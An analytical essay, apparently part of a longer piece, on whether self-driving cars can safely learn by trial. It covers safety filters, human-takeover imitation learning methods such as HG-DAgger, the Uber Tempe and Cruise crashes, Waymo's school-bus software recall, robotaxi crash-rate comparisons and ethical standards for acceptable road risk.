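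Statistically, zero violations in 500,000 steps of the first task shows only that the car violates the constraint less than once in about 167,000 steps, with 95% confidence. At ten steps a second, that is less than five hours of driving. The proof is better evidence, but it depends on the filter being able to simulate what the car will do and on a stopped car always being safe, which isn't true in the fast lane of a highway. Oh and colleagues had also already trained the fallback policy by reinforcement learning in simulation, and their count doesn't include that training.

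Filters can also interfere with learning. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), a learner became unstable and its training error kept growing when its safe controller often took over abruptly. The paper attributes this to sudden jumps in the data between the learner's actions and the controller's. This is compatible with the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which covers algorithms that converge and gives no rate of convergence. But such instability may tempt a developer to let the filter intervene less.

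Other people pose the greatest difficulty for a guarantee of this kind, because a perfect filter has to allow for everything that could happen next, however unlikely. A car at 50 kilometers an hour needs about 12 meters to stop, even if it starts braking immediately, and a pedestrian on the curb five meters ahead could step out at any moment. To be able to stop in two meters, the car would have to slow to about 20 kilometers an hour whenever it came near a pedestrian, so on a busy street it would hardly ever go faster. Developers who want it to keep up with traffic have to assume that most people on the curb will stay there, so the filter can't guarantee the safety of someone who unexpectedly steps out.

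## Trials on real vehicles with a human ready to take over

A safety filter needs a model of the danger before training starts. Developers who let a learner steer a real vehicle usually rely instead on a person who watches and takes control when the learner gets into trouble (a *takeover*). Premise 3 depends heavily on whether takeovers come in time.

### Who decides on the handover

Plain DAgger chooses at random, at every decision, whether the human or the learned policy controls the car, with odds set in advance. With even odds and ten decisions a second, control switches about five times a second, whether or not the car is in trouble.

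Other methods switch control to the expert automatically, based on an estimate of risk or uncertainty. SafeDAgger, as Lemmel and colleagues describe it, trains a second network to predict whether the learner's action would be close to the expert's. If the network predicts a large difference, the expert keeps control. EnsembleDAgger trains several networks on the same task and lets them act only where they roughly agree. ThriftyDAgger gives the expert control in risky situations, at a rate the developers set. Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025), in *ASKDAGGER*, object that this rate stays the same however well the learner is doing.

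Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, in *HG-DAgger*, leave the decision to the human:

1. The developers train a clone on ordinary recordings.
2. The clone drives. When the human expert judges that it has entered an unsafe state, they take over, steer back to safety and return control.
3. The computer records the expert's actions during takeovers only.
4. Training on all the data so far produces the next policy, and the process repeats.

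The human has either full control of the car or none. Kelly and colleagues wanted this because people adjust their steering to how the car responds. If the car drifts to the left, an expert who is only labeling might turn the wheel three degrees to the right. The car doesn't respond, so the expert turns it to six degrees, then nine. The computer records nine degrees as the correct angle, although three would have been enough.

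Switching control causes a similar problem. The car responds to the expert's steering only some of the time, which feels like a delay. People tend to react by changing how they steer or by overcorrecting, and pilots who overcorrect can make an aircraft oscillate. Two policies that are each stable alone can also become unstable when they alternate. Labeling without control is also less safe, since the person who sees the danger can't steer away from it.

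If the learner makes a mistake that the human doesn't consider dangerous, the human doesn't take over, so HG-DAgger adds no correction to the training data.

### Learning when to doubt

HG-DAgger also learns a threshold for risk from the takeovers. The learner consists of several networks, each of which proposes a steering angle and a speed. The computer calculates the variance of the proposed angles and that of the proposed speeds, and combines the two into one number, the *doubt*. If the variances are 3 and 4, the doubt is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

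At each takeover, the computer records the learner's doubt. The threshold is the average of the last quarter of these values, so after 40 takeovers it is the average of the last ten. Kelly and colleagues use only the last quarter because the policies driving during those takeovers were closest to the finished one.

In simulation, the researchers started the finished policy from similar positions on both sides of the doubt threshold. It collided about once every 1,650 meters when it started below the threshold and once every 133 meters when it started above. Tripling the threshold made dangerous parts of the road count as safe, and cutting it to a third made safe parts count as dangerous.

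So the doubt measure contains information about risk, but networks trained on the same data can give the same wrong output. The threshold may also be too high. A person needs time to react, so if doubt rises as the car strays, the value the computer records when the person takes over is higher than the value when the danger began. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, though they suggest it could later trigger a switch to a more cautious controller.

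### A dirt track, a private road and imaginary cars

Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, trained a one-fifth-scale car to race around a dirt track about 30 meters long and 3 meters wide. The car weighed 22 kilograms and made 50 decisions a second. It learned by imitating an expert, a planning program with more than $6,000 worth of positioning sensors, while the learner had one camera and wheel-speed sensors that cost less than $500.

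They compared cloning with DAgger on equal amounts of data. DAgger started from the clone trained on 3,000 recorded decisions. It then did three one-minute training runs, in which the expert made 60%, 36% and about 21% of the decisions. The table gives averages over three one-minute test runs.

| Training decisions | Cloning: share of the minute completed | Cloning: average speed | DAgger: share of the minute completed | DAgger: average speed |
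|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100% | 4.97 m/s | – | – |
| 6,000 | 51% | 6.02 m/s | 100% | 6.02 m/s |
| 9,000 | 53% | 5.79 m/s | 100% | 5.89 m/s |
| 12,000 | 69% | 5.95 m/s | 100% | 6.07 m/s |

The expert averaged 6.05 meters per second. The clone with the least data had learned steering better than speed control, so it drove slowly but stayed on the track. The clones with more data controlled their speed better but steered worse. They drove faster and crashed, in one case on a part of the track with little expert data.

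This is good evidence that interaction helps on a real vehicle, although each policy had only three test runs. A person with a remote control stopped any training run that was about to end in a crash, and Pan and colleagues left those runs out of the data. The track walls were soft plastic tubes, so a late stop could damage the car but was unlikely to hurt anyone. The expert was a program, which doesn't need to feel the car respond, and Pan and colleagues warn that online imitation can be as bad as cloning when the expert is human.

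Kendall and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of imitation to train a full-size car, a two-seat Renault Twizy weighing 500 kilograms, to follow a lane along 250 meters of private road. Driving straight ahead at constant speed required 11 takeovers over that distance, and random actions required 34.

The better of the two learners first compressed each camera image into a short description. After 11 training runs, which took 15 minutes and covered 195.5 meters in all, it drove the whole road without a takeover. The other learned directly from the images. After 35 runs and 37 minutes of training, it still needed the driver to take over once in the test. These are the best results for each method.

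The successful learner's training runs averaged 18 meters and normally ended because the safety driver took control. A car in traffic could hardly be allowed to make that many mistakes. The team also avoided other people, stopping a run and erasing it from the training when another driver wanted to use the road.

Having a safety driver also limited how the car could explore. The algorithm explored by adding random variation to the car's actions. Larger variation allows more exploration, but Kendall and colleagues found that small variation that quickly dies away is easier for the driver to anticipate, so they had to balance exploration against the driver's comfort.

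Kelly and colleagues road-tested HG-DAgger by having a real MG car weave between simulated parked cars, which a computer placed about 30 meters apart on a two-lane road. One person acted as the expert, using an extra steering wheel, extra pedals and a display of the obstacles. Another sat in the car as safety driver.

In 5,000 test decisions, or about a kilometer of driving, the clone hit one simulated car and left the road six times. Plain DAgger had one collision and one departure, and HG-DAgger had neither. Zero collisions in a kilometer is compatible with a true rate of up to about three per kilometer, so the test doesn't establish that HG-DAgger is safe or better than plain DAgger. Kelly and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and say the small amount of data limits the significance of the results. The team had to interrupt some tests because pedestrians or other vehicles entered the area.

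So human supervision worked in all three experiments, but the people in charge had removed most of the danger beforehand.

### What newer methods add

Much of the later work is meant to make better use of the human's time. In the method of Luijkx and colleagues, a robot that is unsure shows the human what it plans to do before doing it. The human can approve the plan, correct it, or point out that it would be right for a different task, and all three answers become training data.

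The answers also show how uncertain the robot was when its plans were wrong. The computer uses this to adjust its threshold so that the robot asks about a chosen share of its failures, such as 90%. The robot also asks at random, because otherwise it would miss every failure where its uncertainty was below the threshold. If a fifth of its actions trigger a random question, the threshold has to catch only 87.5% of failures to reach 90% overall, because the random questions catch a fifth of the remaining 12.5%.

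The method stayed close to the 90% target in simulated tasks where a robot arm picked up and placed objects, and it also worked on a real assembly task. But 90% would be far too low for a car. If a car made ten decisions a second, was about to make a serious mistake in one of every 1,000, and asked for help with 90% of those, a mistake would still get through about every 17 minutes.

Lemmel and colleagues' TubeDAgger calls the expert when the robot strays too far from the expert's usual states. It needed an average of 84 handovers before it learned to control a simulated running robot, compared with 109 for EnsembleDAgger and 536 for LazyDAgger. LazyDAgger is a version of SafeDAgger that returns control to the learner only when doubt has fallen well below the level that triggered the handover. Fewer handovers mean less work for the expert, but TubeDAgger's final policy earned about 15% less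 reward than EnsembleDAgger's. TubeDAgger also has to match the present moment to the corresponding moment in the expert's runs. That would be difficult for a car, because it might wait a minute at a traffic light on one trip and not stop there on another.

Wang and Kantor point out a drawback of letting humans decide. During a long takeover, the expert may move far from the states that the learner would reach by itself, so the data become less relevant to its mistakes. Some recent systems let the expert correct the robot without fully interrupting it, using a control device that moves with the robot and transmits forces. Wang and Kantor object that this is hard work for the expert. Their own policy chooses actions in blocks, so it can't learn from a takeover shorter than one block. They discard these short takeovers, which on a road could include a quick tug at the wheel that prevented a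 crash.

These newer tests used either programs as experts or tasks that gave the human time to think. They make takeovers more useful for learning, but they don't show that a person in a moving car can react in time.

### Twenty-one meters

A car at 50 kilometers an hour covers 13.9 meters a second. If its supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to notice a mistake and act, the car travels 21 meters in that time, and full braking takes another 12. At 10 kilometers an hour, the limit in Kendall and colleagues' experiment, the car travels about 4 meters in the same reaction time and then stops within half a meter.

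A supervisor can therefore catch only mistakes that develop slowly. A car 1.8 meters wide in the middle of a 3.5-meter lane has 85 centimeters to spare on each side. At 50 kilometers per hour, a car pointing one degree off course reaches the edge of the lane in 3.5 seconds, which is enough time for a takeover, but one pointing five degrees off course gets there in 0.7 seconds, which is too short.

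A car's failure to act is even harder to notice. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing ahead. To stop just in front of her with gentle braking, at 3 meters per second squared, the car has to start braking 32 meters away. Until then, a car that is about to brake looks exactly like one that has not recognized her. If the supervisor waits to see whether it brakes, and then takes 1.5 seconds to react, full braking begins 11 meters from her and the car hits her at about 12 kilometers an hour.

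The supervisor could brake earlier, but would then often interrupt a car that was about to act correctly. In training, each unnecessary takeover also hides what the learner would have done. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that HG-DAgger is unsuitable when the human can't recognize and respond to danger quickly.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and a single operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the last seconds went as follows:

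| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes its classification repeatedly, discarding her earlier positions each time | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency, but holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Still looking down |
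| 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |
| 0 | – | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software kept changing its label for Herzberg, but nothing blocked the operator's view of her path during those 5.6 seconds. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car could see a person at the edge of the road from 637 feet (194 meters) away. At 45 miles an hour, the car needed about 53 meters to stop, assuming a 1.5-second reaction and the braking that police measured as possible on that road. An operator who noticed Herzberg as late as 2.6 seconds before the impact could therefore have stopped in time. The NTSB likewise concludes that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made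 it less severe.

But the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down toward the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, and nothing had happened. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's cars had completed it about 50,000 times.

The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a machine closely when it almost always works. She had completed three weeks of training, had no disciplinary record at the company, and had received a reward for her performance. Uber also found that 18 operators had broken its ban on phones in the 11 months up to February 2018, even though managers rarely checked the videos from inside the cars.

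Uber had made the system dependent on the operator. Its software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators say they routinely encountered such pedestrians. The one-second delay was meant to prevent needless hard braking after false alarms. The system was not designed to brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash that full braking could no longer prevent. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

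Until the autumn of 2017, a second Uber employee sat in the car, mainly to make notes on a laptop, but they could also watch the road. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator, which let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two operators.

The NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's poor risk management and weak supervision of its operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

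Developers were using the car in Tempe to test an unfinished system and collect data. The car was not exploring or learning by trial as it drove, so the crash is evidence about human supervision, not about any particular learning method. Exploration would add deliberate uncertainty to what the supervisor has to watch.

### Better cars, less attentive supervisors

A human supervisor can become a weaker safeguard as the learner improves. The supervisor can't look away for long when the learner needs correcting every 18 meters, but has little reason to keep watching when it drives for hours without a mistake.

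A count of takeovers can mislead if the supervisor pays less attention as the car improves. Suppose the car makes one dangerous mistake an hour and its supervisor misses 5% of them. A mistake then gets through every 20 hours on average. If the car improves and makes a tenth as many mistakes, but the supervisor now misses half of them, one still gets through every 20 hours. Takeovers fall from 19 every 20 hours to one, while the danger to other people stays the same. These numbers are invented, and one crash can't show how quickly attention declines.

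Further improvement to the car eventually helps even if nobody is watching, because the supervisor can't miss more mistakes than the car makes. In the example, it helps once the car makes fewer than one dangerous mistake in 20 hours. The risky period comes before that, when the car drives well enough that its supervisor stops paying attention but still makes too many dangerous mistakes to drive unsupervised.

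The learner also gets less from its supervisor as it improves. Kendall and colleagues expected rarer takeovers to weaken the training signal, because their car learned only from the distance it drove before a takeover. In the last round of HG-DAgger, the learner avoided unsafe states so well that the expert supplied fewer corrections than planned. The threshold used by Luijkx and colleagues also depends on known failures. When failures become rare, the computer has to find enough of them by looking further back, to a time when the policy was worse.

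Companies can take steps to keep operators attentive. After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again, monitored their attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also limited its tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour. The NTSB says these changes begin to address the problems it found. The lower speed helps even a perfectly attentive operator, because the car travels 17 meters in 1.5 seconds instead of 30.

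Premise 3 is too strong for a slow car on an empty private road, where human takeovers and a speed limit can make serious harm very unlikely. It is right about ordinary traffic, where a human supervisor is not a reliable safeguard because some mistakes leave too little time to react and people stop watching for rare ones. Automatic braking can catch some mistakes the supervisor misses, as it probably would have in Tempe. The remaining harm depends on how often the policy makes dangerous mistakes.

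## What driverless cars have learned on public roads, and at what cost

Robotaxis now carry passengers with no human driver in the car to take over. If these cars learned by trial as they drove, every trip would expose passengers and other people on the road to the risks of training.

### A fixed policy, then a new release

Companies must report safety defects to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. One such filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes how Waymo changes its cars' behavior through software releases. The release of August 20, 2025, introduced a fault, and the release of November 5 was meant to remove it. Waymo identified the 3,067 faulty cars by the software they ran, which only makes sense if all cars on the same release follow the same policy. If each car adjusted its own network after every trip, its release number would soon be a poor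 guide to how it drove.

Waymo's cars drive with a fixed policy and don't learn on the road. The company looks for failures in the data they collect, engineers build and test a new version, and then the whole fleet gets it. We can call this a *slow trial loop*. Other companies may work differently, but a car that retrained itself while driving would be using a policy nobody had tested.

Like DAgger, the slow loop gets data from states that the learner's own policy reaches. Most of the other steps differ.

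| | DAgger | Waymo's slow trial loop |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The unfinished policy, at times sharing control with the expert | A tested release, with nobody at the wheel |
| Which states get a label | Every state the policy reaches | Those that the company or outsiders notice as failures |
| Who labels them | The expert, by naming the right action | Engineers, by finding the cause and changing the software |
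| When the policy changes | After every round | With each regular release, or in an urgent update |
| Checks before the next policy acts | None required | Validation, then a gradual rollout |

A round of DAgger in the kart game lasted one lap, but Waymo's first cars received an urgent update 44 days after the first known case of its 2025 fault. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo has reported, its fleet would have driven about 25 million miles in that time, though it may have been driving less then.

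In the slow loop, as in HG-DAgger, a mistake goes uncorrected if nobody notices it. A new version can also be worse than the one before, as can happen between rounds of DAgger; Waymo's fault, for example, came with an update.

### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, then ran over her (Automotive News Europe, *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*, 2024). The Cruise car stopped but, according to Luu's notes on a law firm's investigation, then started moving again with the woman stuck underneath and dragged her 20 feet (6 meters). She survived with serious injuries.

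Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why its robotaxi had struck a woman and dragged her 20 feet. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and its own position, so it drove on instead of making an emergency stop. This is one event in a crash count, but another driver started it and Cruise's software made it worse.

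The slow loop had little chance to work here. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. According to Cruise, one reason the state gave was that the company had failed to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine executives. A single crash revealed the fault, and the person harmed was a pedestrian, not a customer.

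Simulation could have found part of this fault. Engineers can easily simulate a car that has correctly detected hitting a person, and check that it stays where it is. But the real car failed to identify what it had hit. A simulator that supplies exact positions, as Gigaflow does, would have hidden that error. Finding it would have required realistic sensor data for somebody lying partly under the car, and an engineer who thought to include such a case. There are few real recordings to check such a simulation against.

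### Waymo and the stopped school buses

When a school bus in Texas stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, drivers must stop and wait. Waymo's cars often stopped but then drove on too early.

Waymo told NHTSA that the problem arose from a feature designed to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. The feature had not caused the problem until the August release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

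The first known case of the fault came on September 22, 2025, when a Waymo car slowed to five miles an hour and then passed a bus. In October, Waymo's engineers looked into a rise in such events and found the cause. A safety committee approved an urgent update on October 30, which reached the last cars on November 17. By then, Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

Waymo's cars put children getting on and off school buses at risk. In one of the 19 violations documented by the Austin school district, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district had cameras on all its buses, so some of the failures were found by outsiders rather than by Waymo's own monitoring.

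Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses after the update. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports five more violations between November 5 and November 20, some of which may have involved cars that did not yet have the new software. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the district had counted 24.

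The district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while school buses were running, about eight hours each school day, until the problem was solved. Waymo disagreed. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether the company would comply. A pause would have removed the danger while the engineers looked for the right fix.

A pass on January 12, 2026 had a different immediate cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car then passed the bus as students were boarding. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Safe-exploration methods rely on expert queries like this one, which failed because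 the expert was wrong.

One of the Atlanta cases may have had yet another cause. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near students getting off, and turned left around it. Waymo said the bus was blocking a driveway and its lights and stop sign weren't visible to the car, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. If so, teaching cars to keep waiting after they have stopped would not have prevented this case.

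In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had counted came after Waymo finished the update. The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post on NHTSA's filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. NHTSA hasn't yet determined what caused the later incidents, and the January case shows that they may not all come from the original fault.

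It is also hard to say whether Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, so Waymo's 24 are a tiny share, but its cars are also a small share of the traffic. A fair comparison would divide each group's illegal passes by the number of times it encountered a stopped bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for its number of encounters, along with its related tests and simulations.

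Simulation could probably have found the original fault. School bus stops are common and predictable, and the bus stands still, so it hardly matters that replayed vehicles can't react. Waymo could have replayed recorded stops with the August software and checked whether the car waited until the stop arm folded in. The January failure would have been harder to find this way, because Waymo would also have had to simulate a remote assistant who sometimes gives the wrong answer.

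### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxis include ordinary Model Y cars and a newer vehicle, the Cybercab. Cybercabs crashed eight times in their first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Four of those crashes happened during driverless taxi service, at about 8 kilometers an hour or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in faster tests, even though a test driver was in the car.

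These figures don't show what the software did wrong, if anything, or whether a later release corrected it. Reported crashes can also include events that aren't driving mistakes around other road users. In September 2026, a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles an hour, and a passenger later said they had sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists this as a crash with a fixed object.

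NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition alleging that the robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes, among an estimated 1,000 vehicles. In October 2026 it began evaluating whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, schoolchildren were again among the people put at risk. But simulation should have found this fault easily, because a test needs to include only the school-zone speed limit and the hours when it applies, with no other traffic.

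Motorhead (2026), a newsletter writer critical of Tesla, uses NHTSA crash reports to argue in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that crashes of Tesla's robotaxis have grown faster than the miles they drive. He finds the same for FSD, the driver-assistance system in Tesla's ordinary cars. But a crash rate can rise without the software getting worse if more of the miles are driven on riskier roads. The share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% within a year. If city miles were five times as dangerous as highway miles, that shift alone would raise the overall crash rate by about 10%. Separate crash rates for each kind of road would be needed to tell whether the software has got worse.

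### Crash rates against human drivers

Travis County, which includes Austin, had 15,872 crashes in 2024. The Texas Tribune (2026) counted fewer than two dozen crashes involving autonomous vehicles in Austin that year, based on federal reports. The comparison means little without knowing how many miles autonomous vehicles and other vehicles drove.

Waymo publishes both crashes and miles. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers:

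| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row is based on three crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Allowing for chance, the long-run average could be as high as about nine, which is still far below 58. Waymo's cars also had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers.

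To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA. The figures for human drivers come from police records in the same areas and cover passenger vehicles on surface streets. Because busy districts have more crashes, Waymo weights the human figures toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. Both counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

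NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo adjusts the injury rate for human drivers upward to include them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so in 2022 the United States had 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so the vehicle rate is the right comparison. The human figure in the Gigaflow paper, one crash per 829,000 kilometers, is close to the national rate for crashes. Counted per vehicle, it would be about one per 460,000 kilometers.

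*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier, peer-reviewed study from Waymo's own research program, covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmarks, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Outsiders can check the crashes against federal data, but the mileage figures come from Waymo.

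The average human crash rate includes crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and by people in old cars without modern safety features, so it is easier to beat than the rate for sober, attentive drivers in new cars. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to compare crash rates with unimpaired drivers. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and the cities it covers get hardly any snow. These limitations make the exact percentages uncertain, but the errors would have to be very large to reverse the result for injuries.

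A raw list of Waymo's crashes looks worse than these rates because the company must report any contact that causes damage. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of its reported crashes changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Of its roughly 180 injury crashes, 88 were rear-end collisions, the type in which its advantage is smallest, at 48%. The figures don't show which vehicle was in front, but a car stopped at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

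### Learning from a fleet

An average like this can hide a new fault. The fault that led Waymo to recall its software caused no collisions, so it doesn't appear in the injury rates. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall even when its latest software update makes it worse at waiting for school buses.

The slow loop works best on mistakes that are frequent and usually harmless. Waymo received a dozen citations before anyone was hurt, although the later passes show that such warnings don't guarantee a complete repair. With the Cruise car, the first known warning was a woman's injury. If a danger is rare and nearly always ends in a crash, the earlier calculation also applies to a fleet, and a company that drives enough to count on seeing one such crash should expect about three. Near misses and simulation can reduce that number, but only if they reproduce the danger.

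Waymo's record is good evidence that a tested policy can drive more safely than the average person, but it doesn't measure the danger of an unfinished one. Waymo (2023) reports two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles without a driver, and even those miles weren't driven by a network starting from random weights. Kendall and colleagues trained a car from random weights, and it averaged 18 meters per training run. At that rate, a million miles would take about 89 million runs, most of them ending with a person taking over.

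## When the risk of real-world trial is acceptable

Simulation and supervision can reduce the harm an unfinished policy causes in traffic, but they can't eliminate it. Premise 4 is that nobody may impose that harm on road users. Whether this premise is right depends on what makes a risk acceptable.

Driverless test cars that are still slightly worse than human drivers are a hard case. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Nidhi Kalra of the US research organization RAND pointed out that permitting such cars would cause more crashes at first, but might save more lives overall if early use helped developers improve them quickly.

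An example with invented numbers makes the case easier to judge. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose the test cars' death rate is 10% higher than human drivers' and the trial lasts a billion miles. Human drivers would have had about 11 deaths over that distance and the test cars would have about 12, so the trial causes roughly one extra death. Suppose also that, because of the trial, a car 10% safer than human drivers arrives a year earlier and does a tenth of the country's driving. It would save about 327 lives in that year.

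### Three standards

A standard of *no added risk to anyone* forbids this trial and almost all other road use. Even a car that is much safer on average adds risk for somebody, such as a child getting off a school bus that the software fails to recognize. A weaker version of the standard applies to groups instead of individuals. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites a European Commission report recommending that no category of road user should face more risk, even if total harm falls. The test car fails this version too, because if it raises the total risk, it must raise the risk for at least one group.

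If the standard is *lower total harm than human driving*, the test car fails when harm is counted over the trial alone but passes easily when it is counted over the whole program. In 2017, a German government ethics commission adopted a standard of this kind, now called *positive risk balance*. It held that licensing automated cars is justifiable only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving.

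If only people who had agreed to a risk could be exposed to it, passengers and safety drivers could take part in a trial, but pedestrians could not be exposed. This standard would keep the test car off public roads. It would also keep off a car ten times safer than a human driver, because pedestrians haven't agreed to that risk either. They haven't agreed to the risk from human drivers, but society allows it because everybody may use the roads under the same rules and most people benefit. That justification is weaker for a trial that mainly benefits a company and its future customers.

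| Standard | Test car, slightly worse than human drivers | Car much safer than human drivers on average |
|---|---|---|
| No added risk to anyone | Fails | Usually fails |
| Lower total harm, counted during the trial | Fails | Passes |
| Lower total harm, counted over decades | Passes if the trial really speeds up improvement | Passes |
| Risk only for those who agreed | Fails on public roads | Fails on public roads |

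Society lets teenagers drive even though they are worse than average at it. Kalra's testimony to Congress, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), compares automated cars to teenagers, who need experience to become good drivers and endanger others while they get it. The law limits that danger by setting a minimum age and restricting learners.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, questions how far this comparison goes. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2026), he imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. Young drivers are tolerable today partly because there are few of them, they mature within some years, and other drivers compensate for their mistakes. These conditions may not hold for a fleet in which every car runs the same immature policy.

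### The case for early deployment

Kalra and David Groves made the best-known case for accepting imperfect cars in RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017). Together with Kalra's related work, it can be set out like this:

1. Human drivers kill a great many people, more than 37,000 in the United States in 2016.
2. Test driving can't prove beforehand that a car is safe, so anyone who insists on such proof is in effect choosing to wait.
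3. Automated cars improve by driving on public roads, and improve faster when more of them do.
4. New cars take decades to replace old ones, so a late start still costs lives long afterwards.

Therefore regulators should allow automated cars once they are somewhat safer than the average driver, without waiting for them to be nearly perfect.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates this with two scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, cover 80% of miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect in 2040. Buyers then adopt them faster, and the cars cover 80% of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

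Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. Introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives in the near term in most scenarios and in the long term in all of them. The article discloses that Kalra's husband was then president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the research.

The figures depend on assumptions about how fast self-driving cars will spread and improve. The user supplies these assumptions, and the model calculates the resulting deaths (Kalra and Groves, 2017). One critic quoted by Medical Xpress (2017) called the analysis "deeply speculative". The early scenario is also out of date, since nobody could buy such a car in 2020.

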